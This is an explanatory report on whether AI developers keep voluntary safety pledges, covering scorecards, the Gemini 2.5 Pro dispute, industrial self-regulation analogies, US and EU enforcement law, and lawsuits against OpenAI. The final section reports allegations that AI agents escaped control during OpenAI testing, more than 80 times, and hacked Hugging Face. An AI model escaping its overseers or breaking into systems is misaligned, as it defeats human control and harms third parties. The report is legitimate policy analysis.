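| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

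OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The median was 50.0% and the standard deviation 19.5 percentage points. Abstracts of different versions of the paper give the average as 52%, 53% or 54%. The published results give 53.3%, which matches the full list of scores, with its 256 passes.

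The high score for labelling is partly an artefact of the scoring, because companies that make no audio or image models passed all four indicators automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%.

A similar rule affects the average score for model weights, the lowest of the eight. The average is 22.9% in the published results but 17% in the abstract. The detailed scores in the longer version of the paper explain the difference. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir three passes out of three by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without those three passes, the average falls to 16.7%. Ten other companies scored zero, and the highest scores not given by default were two out of three, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

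The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. The later group had slightly less time to publish, but both had more than 15 months, so the researchers suspected that the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the pledges described. Inflection, an original signatory, scored 36.7%. The other six, which averaged 74.4%, are exactly the companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership earned them points on two of the indicators for sharing information, but leaving those two out narrows the gap between early and later signatories only from about 24 points to 22, so credit for membership explains little of it.

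### One pledge, several fair scores

The pledge on reporting flaws shows how much depends on the rubric. Companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". (A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding security flaws.) Wang and colleagues made this into two indicators:

- The company runs a bounty, contest or prize that covers its flagship system, rewards reports of safety problems and is open to outsiders.
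- The company has extended an existing bug bounty to its AI systems.

Four of the 16 companies passed the first test and seven passed the second, which gives 11 passes out of 32, or 34.4%. But the pledge lists two options joined by "or". Google and Meta took one of them, extending their existing programmes, and got half marks. Anthropic got full marks for what appears to be a single programme. If either option counts as keeping the pledge, eight companies kept it and the score rises to 50%.

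A stricter test is just as easy to defend. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, reported that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was then assessing the companies' safety work, said the wording was so vague that such a programme "arguably complies". He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, citing its 2023 announcement of the programme, which is hard to reconcile with Stein-Perlman's description. If a bounty had to cover jailbreaks, and the exclusions were still in place at the end of 2024, at most four of the 16 companies would have passed.

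The same facts therefore support scores on this pledge ranging from 50% down to 25% or less. The companies score themselves even more generously. Salesforce counted its bug bounty as fulfilling the pledge, but the researchers found no statement that the bounty covered its AI systems and gave it no credit.

These choices have less effect on the overall average. Treating the bounty pledge as one either-or test raises the average from 53.3% to 54.5%. Giving each of the eight commitments equal weight, however many indicators it has, lowers the average to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly robust, but a difference of a few points between two companies means very little.

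The choice of model is a more serious problem. The July 2023 text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that was far from the frontier when it came out, so the text Microsoft signed did not require it to publish a report on Phi-4. A lawyer would probably mark several reporting indicators "not applicable", but someone who had heard that Microsoft would report on its models might well prefer the researchers' approach.

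### Does silence count as failure?

The main objection to the study is that a company could do everything it promised and still score zero because it had published nothing. Wang and colleagues accept this, and they accept that companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish. Describing the security around model weights in detail could help a thief, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. They reply that the companies made these promises publicly, partly to earn public trust, and had spoken in favour of transparency. Each indicator on weight security was also met by at least one company, so the others could probably have published something without revealing much sensitive information.

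The strength of that reply depends on the pledge. The researchers wrote that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They conceded too much, because the commitment on red-teaming also includes a promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports. Under those two commitments, a company that publishes nothing about a model the pledge covers has failed to keep its word. The two commitments account for ten of the 30 indicators, with an average score of 55.6%. On the other 20, a zero means only that outsiders cannot tell whether the company did what it pledged.

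So the figure for weight security is weak evidence that ten companies left their models unprotected. A company has its own reasons to protect its most valuable asset, and equally good reasons not to disclose how it does so. The theory of disclosure suggests that what readers can infer from silence depends largely on those reasons.

The method also errs in the companies' favour. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for shared standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Meta passed on protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers deliberately gave credit for such steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

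Excluding press reports also helped companies' scores. OpenAI passed all three red-teaming indicators based on its documentation for o1 and a network of outside testers announced in 2023. Under the rubric, a company gets credit for describing its tests even if it rushed them. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week, and that an insider said "We basically failed at the process."

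In an earlier check that used different evidence, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information, which largely agrees with their own results. But both checks rely on what companies chose to say, so they could have the same errors.

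### Later scorecards

Newer scorecards mostly rate how good a company's practices are, not whether it kept its promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight developers for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that exceeds human abilities. A company can get a poor grade without breaking any promise, since it may never have promised what the panel wanted.

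*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, whose team included Klyman and Bommasani from the White House study, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The team also changed the indicators and the set of companies, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, they don't support the hope that disclosure would improve on its own once companies had made public pledges.

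### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

A scorecard combines hundreds of small judgements into one number. The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what one of those judgements involves.

Google was among the developers that accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May 2024. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has four other passages that bear on Gemini. The companies affirmed that they would "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering internal and external evaluations "as appropriate" (commitment I). They also promised public transparency about how they were carrying this out, with exceptions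 for risk and commercial secrets (commitment VII), and agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks (commitment VIII). None of these passages sets a deadline for publishing a report, and the text does not define "deploying".

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". It published no model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that Google had not published one because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into production. By 3 April, according to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

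Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with specific results, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a longer technical report followed in late June.

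*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accuses Google of breaking the "spirit" of commitment I by publishing its first report so late and leaving out external tests. It also says Google "explicitly violated" commitment VIII by not stating whether governments had taken part, even when reporters asked.

The first accusation is the weaker one. Commitment I requires a company to assess risks before deployment. Google said it had, and nobody has published evidence that it hadn't. PauseAI's quotation of the clause also replaces the words "internal and" before "external evaluations" with an ellipsis, which makes outside testing look more central than it is in the original. A promise to "publicly report" loses much of its value if millions of people are already using the model, but the drafters did not write "before release", so a company that publishes after 22 days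 has still reported.

Earlier that spring, Fortune (2025) had also accused Google of reneging on its White House commitments. Those commitments set no deadline for reports either, but they refer to "public releases". A model that anyone can use for free is publicly released, so the "experimental" label is a poor defence.

The accusation about commitment VIII is much stronger. For five months Google did not say whether any government had tested the model. The clause specifically mentions governments, and readers of the April documents could not tell whether one had been involved. Google could argue that the phrase "third-party external testers" counted as an explanation, since the clause doesn't require names.

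### What Google told the legislators

Members of the British Parliament first tried to get an answer from ministers. In June 2025, one asked whether the government would hold talks with Google about its compliance. Another question, submitted on 2 July, the day the first was answered, asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces both answers. Feryal Clark opened each by saying that she generally expected signatories to keep their word, then said that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all major developers.

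On 29 August, sixty parliamentarians from several parties signed PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. According to Nolan, it asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name every outside tester and give the test dates.

Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute and "other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company also told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

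The spokesperson described the checks as "part of our development process", which most people would take to mean before release. Google could say that the institute tested the model during development if the March version was only an experiment, but if that version was the release, the institute saw the model too late to affect it. Whether the safety report was late and whether the government's test came before the launch therefore both depend on what "deployment" means.

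However, the institute's late testing did not clearly break the Seoul text, which mentions evaluations by a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where it is headquartered. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory was Google, which is American. The institute got access to Gemini 3 before its release, according to the parliamentary question that Narayan answered in January 2026. The public record does not show whether the letter contributed to this.

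Google was hardly alone in 2025. TIME and Nolan describe several similar cases.

| Model | Safety report | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research (February) | Published 22 days after release | It had tested the tool rigorously |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | First version after 22 days, detailed results after 34 | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
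| Meta's Llama 4 | About as short as Google's first card | None reported |
| xAI's Grok 4 (July) | None by the end of August | None reported |

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because it was nearby. These cases can't give a rate of compliance, because there are too few of them and they were obviously chosen for being bad. But each company that gave an explanation relied on a term that the pledges defined loosely, such as what counts as a release or as a frontier model.

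### A pledge with a control group

Even a perfect scorecard would not show whether the White House pledges changed what companies did, because that depends on how they would have behaved without signing. Researchers studying a pledge in the chemical industry have come closer to measuring such an effect, since they had independent data and a group of companies that never made the pledge for comparison.

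In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on pollution and safety that all its members had to adopt. In the early years companies reported on their own progress. The association did not require outside audits, and it expelled no company for failing to follow the codes.

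*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data from 1987 to 1996 on more than 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. American law required these facilities to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and on some estimates they improved more slowly.

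Emissions were falling across the industry in those years, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the pledge.

Later findings are more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that the programme reduced industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that a company bears much of the damage from an explosion at its plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

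If the same holds for AI, developers should be better at protecting their model weights, which they own, than at publishing unflattering test results. The White House scores show the opposite, with 23% for weight security and 64% for public reporting. The most likely explanation is that the scores reflect what companies publish, and companies publish little about security.

### A pledge that someone could enforce

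The clothing industry allows a rare comparison between a binding agreement and a company-led programme that worked on the same problem in the same country at the same time. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within months, Western clothing companies had set up two programmes to inspect and repair their suppliers' factories.

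| | Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 200 companies, many of them European, and two global union federations | Fewer than 30 North American companies, including Walmart and Gap |
| Control | Companies and unions, with equal votes | A board led by the companies, with some outside members |
| Could unions take a company to arbitration? | Yes, and courts could enforce the award | No |
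| Repairs completed by late 2018, on its own count | About 90% | 93% |

The unions used their power twice, in 2016, when they brought cases against two clothing brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers carry out repairs on time or negotiated terms that let the suppliers afford them. The tribunal ruled in 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

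The Alliance did at least as well as the Accord on the share of repairs completed. Legal force may still have made a difference. The Accord covered more than twice as many factories, the two programmes used similar safety standards, and some factories belonged to both, so the Alliance may have benefited from work the Accord had brought about. Each programme also counted its own repairs. The clearest difference is that, under the Accord, someone outside the company could demand and obtain money from a brand that fell behind.

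Even though the terms were binding, confidentiality in the arbitrations kept outsiders from officially learning which two brands the unions had accused. Both cases ended in settlements, so the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the agreement.

### What carries over to AI

Responsible Care suggests that signing a voluntary AI pledge is poor evidence of better conduct, but it does not show that AI pledges have failed. The chemical companies that joined were dirtier than average, whereas the first companies to sign the White House pledges were leading developers that may already have been doing more than most. There are also few non-signers to compare them with, because nearly all the large Western developers have signed something.

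The Accord is harder to copy for AI than it looks. The brands could threaten to stop buying from the factories, and the unions represented the people at risk. AI developers, by contrast, mostly make promises about their own conduct, and nobody represents everyone a model might harm. The Accord's repairs were also unusually easy to specify. An engineer can say that a column needs strengthening by June and inspect it later, but "empowering trust and safety teams", another White House pledge, has no such endpoint.

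In both industries, researchers or inspectors could observe something that mattered to the people affected, such as toxic releases or missing fire doors. The closest equivalents for AI are dates. Anyone can note when a model became available and when its safety report appeared, so PauseAI could document a 22-day gap without Google's help. Outsiders could not have worked out when the AI Security Institute got the model, and that date became public only because Google chose to tell a reporter.

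## Who can enforce an AI commitment in law?

The garment unions could take a brand to arbitration because they had signed the Accord with it. Most people who want an AI developer to keep its commitments have signed nothing with the company. They must find another legal basis for a claim or persuade a public official to bring one. American law offers five main routes, which the table simplifies.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who may sue | Usual remedy | Main obstacle |
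|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement with definite terms, the claimant's own performance, a breach and a loss | The parties, and outsiders they meant to benefit | Money, occasionally an order to perform | The public is not a party |
| Reliance on a promise (promissory estoppel) | A clear promise, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss | Whoever relied on it | Money, often limited to what the reliance cost | Developers usually reserve the right to change their policies |
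| Charitable trust | Assets given for a charitable purpose, and a use that betrays it | The state attorney general; directors and some donors in limited cases | Return of the assets, changes in governance | Donors often have no right to sue |
| Consumer deception (section 5 of the FTC Act) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order to stop | The agency has to want the case |
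| Securities fraud | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly, and a loss it caused | Investors who traded the shares; the Securities and Exchange Commission | Money | Danger to the public is not a loss to investors |

### Contracts and reliance

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is a contract, but only OpenAI and the government can readily enforce it. If an analyst fed an American's location history into a model, that person would have to show that the two parties meant to give people like them a right to sue, and courts seldom find that in government contracts. A developer's business customers are in a better position to enforce its commitments, but only if they negotiate for that right. A bank, for example, could insist on a clause requiring the developer to follow the current version of its safety framework until the contract ends. Without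 such a clause, the bank can usually bring a claim only about the service it bought.

Promissory estoppel allows a court to enforce a promise that someone relied on, even if the developer got nothing in return. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in 2023 and turned down a job that paid $50,000 a year more, because Anthropic had promised in its policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The promise was fairly clear and the loss is easy to calculate. But the policy also let Anthropic's board amend it, so a court might well find it unreasonable to rely on the promise lasting. Even if the engineer won, Anthropic would owe money but would not have to pause.

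The British government would have an even weaker claim over pre-release testing. It arguably relied on the Bletchley agreement when it chose not to legislate, but Clifford had already called that agreement non-binding. English courts also generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence, so the government could not have used it to sue.

### Promises to consumers

The FTC has used section 5 to enforce promises that companies had no duty to make. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to its users. Facebook settled by accepting an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching that order. The FTC usually needs an order like this before it can fine a company, because it generally cannot impose a fine for a first deception under section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency also could not use its usual court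 procedure to recover consumers' money.

To enforce a promise to delay training a dangerous model, the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. This would be harder than for a privacy promise, which affects whether people sign up because it concerns their own data, whereas a delay protects everyone, including people who never use the model. It would be easier to show against a company that advertises its concern for safety. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a developer's safety framework.

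State attorneys general can sue under similar state laws, often with stronger penalties. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June under its deceptive-practices act and several other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states had sued the company by mid-November. Those suits mostly concern what ChatGPT told children and vulnerable adults, so they will establish little about safety frameworks.

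### Why vague promises rarely count

Many deception claims fail because a court decides that the statement was puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on or for anyone to prove false. The federal appeals court for California and other western states decided one such case, about Hewlett-Packard (HP), in 2017.

HP published a code of conduct and promoted its ethical standards. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an internal investigation found that he had broken the code, partly through inaccurate expense reports. A pension fund that owned HP shares argued that the company had misled investors by promoting the code while its chief executive was ignoring it. The court upheld the dismissal of the case. It regarded a code of conduct as inherently aspirational, a description of how staff should behave rather than a guarantee that they always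 do. If courts treated such codes as guarantees, almost any employee misconduct could become securities fraud.

A developer is safe from a legal claim if it writes only "we take safety seriously," but "outside experts tested this model for two weeks before release" is a statement of fact that a court can find false. OpenAI's statement that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to a statement of fact, though a judge would first have to decide which safeguards it covered.

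The HP judges also doubted that investors would care that the company had published a code, because securities rules required it to publish one. Developers could now argue the same about safety frameworks, which California requires them to publish. The argument would be weaker for a specific procedure in a framework, because the developer chose to include it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He later sued, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had promised to keep it a nonprofit developing AI for humanity's benefit. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, alleging breach of a contract he called the "Founding Agreement". No signed document had that name, and he pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. He dropped that suit in June and filed a new one in federal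 court in August.

The claims before the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its investment. A charitable-trust claim does not require a bargain with agreed terms. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the court had to consider whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it when the nonprofit's board gave up sole control of the for-profit arm.

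The public evidence for the promise was suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 clearly described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but it did not promise that OpenAI would never change. Musk's lawyers also had a journal from the early days in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Brockman wrote this long before the lawsuit, which makes it more credible than his testimony. But it is mainly evidence of how he thought the founders should treat Musk, not of the terms of Musk's donations. The hours of testimony about why OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 concerned his honesty more than those terms.

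OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that its lawyers said his donations carried no conditions. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to make it part of Tesla. According to the Daily Journal, Musk told the jury that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. If so, he knew about the plan years before he sued, and part of his complaint at the time was about his share.

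The jury never had to weigh any of this. Musk had three years to bring a charitable-trust claim and sued on 5 August 2024, so he was too late if the claim arose before 5 August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial, because the two sides disputed the facts.

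On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. By then she was already hearing evidence on remedies, and Musk's expert had spent an hour explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

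No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI made the alleged promise, whether Musk's donations created a trust, or whether OpenAI broke it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the result technical. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts". Savitt was partly right, because the jury had to reject Musk's account of the timing. But The Decoder notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline on their verdict form, so his claim that they rejected Musk's wider story goes too far.

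Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had met the deadline was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

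The case shows how hard it can be to time a lawsuit when a developer moves away from a promise in small steps. A court may decide that suing after the first step is too early, but if the plaintiff waits until the breach is obvious, it may find that the time limit started years before. For Anthropic's promise to pause, the dated versions would at least make it easy to establish when each change happened.

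### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

State attorneys general have much clearer authority than a donor to protect charitable assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit in 2025. Mathew (2025) reported in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI* that Bonta's office did not see how the suit served the state's public interest. The San Francisco Foundation published a petition urging Bonta to act separately to ensure that OpenAI's charitable assets went to independent nonprofits, but the petitioners had no power to compel him.

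OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm that year and needed Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, not to object. In May OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that its charitable mission had "remained its North Star". After reports of young users' deaths, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that the mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

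In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in return for written commitments. OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to give advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and told California it would stay in the state.

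These terms avoid the problems that Musk faced. The text is public, officials who can enforce it helped negotiate it, and nobody has to reconstruct it from ten-year-old emails. OpenAI cannot loosen the terms by publishing a new version, as it can with its Preparedness Framework. However, most of the terms settle who makes a decision and what they may consider. OpenAI could follow the undertakings exactly even if the safety committee reviewed a dangerous model and approved it. Members of the public cannot enforce the undertakings or see the committee's deliberations.

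### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

In the undertakings, the attorneys general could ask for specific terms. With SB 53, California instead made developers legally responsible for following safety frameworks that they write themselves. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

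Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and risks from using its own models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore allows a rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026, but a company that violates its framework before rewriting it breaks the law.

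The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the law had been in force in March 2025, Google would very likely have faced a penalty for publishing its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late. To avoid one, it would have had to argue that an "experimental" release to hundreds of millions of people was mainly an evaluation.

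SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI might well escape liability for saying that it had complied, because its framework was ambiguous. But the exemption covers only statements, so if a court decided that the framework required the missing safeguards, OpenAI's good faith would not excuse its failure to use them.

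Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a company that ran a model for 30 days without required safeguards might have committed one violation or 30. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the chance of escaping detection weakens the deterrent further.

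Employees have a small role in enforcement. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, but cannot sue over the violation itself.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could limit the law's effect on military work. If such a contract required OpenAI to supply models without a safeguard it had promised in its framework, the contract might override the law, and outsiders would need to read the contract to find out.

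### Which document counts?

Several developers have more than one framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. A company could put its minimum legal duties in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, then argue that the state can enforce only the first.

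That argument might not succeed. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, a definition that largely fits the voluntary policies. The attorney general could also sue a company over a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it made the statement. No court appears to have decided the question, so anyone claiming that a developer broke SB 53 should first check which document the developer has designated for compliance and whether the disputed promise is in it.

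### New York and Europe

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it, and the amended version largely follows SB 53.

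The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that signs that chapter agrees to write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so.

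| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Can the developer's own framework bind it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a way of meeting duties under the Act |
| Time limit for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
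| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to banned uses of AI, not to the duties of model developers. Even at 3%, a developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a $600 million fine in Europe, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have fined a developer under these provisions.

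### California sues OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face led to the first major enforcement case over a frontier developer's safety practices. SB 53's reporting rule did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The July 2025 draft also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025). Hugging Face could arguably have shown such damage.

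California Attorney General Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the unfair-competition law allows the state to sue over a business practice that breaks another law.

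Much of the complaint is about OpenAI's commitments. Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Some of the assurances are specific enough to test. If OpenAI's staff went weeks without noticing that agents had escaped, the company could not easily defend a promise of constant oversight as puffery, though a vaguer promise of "robust" monitoring would be easier to defend. The public-nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, since the state argues that the testing itself endangered the public.

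Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct. Boone quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. The complaint disputes the claim about OpenAI's effort, alleging that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with material already public.

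No court has ruled on these allegations. But the suit could uncover evidence that outsiders could not obtain in the February and July disputes, such as the papers of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A judge can order a company to produce such documents, and some may become public if the case reaches trial. A settlement could leave most of them confidential.

### Do these laws reward vagueness?

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to give outside testers every new model for 14 days before release, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". The first gives its testers 10 days, and the second does no outside testing. The first was more careful, but it has probably violated SB 53 while the second probably hasn't, so a lawyer advising either company would recommend the second wording.

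SB 53 does little to prevent this. The July 2025 draft required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", and the committee proposed annual outside audits from 2030. The final law includes neither. It does add an explicit duty to comply with the framework, which the committee's summary of the draft does not mention. Compared with the draft, the final law makes developers more clearly liable for what they write but gives them more freedom to write very little. *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

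It is hard to tell whether the law has already made frameworks vaguer. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which fits the theory, but it gave other reasons. OpenAI's framework already left most safeguards to its discretion in April 2025, before SB 53 passed. A company that wants to look responsible to customers and recruits also has some reason to stay specific. Since the fine is small, a developer's lawyers may worry more about a suit like Bonta's, in which the state can use a broken promise as evidence of deception.

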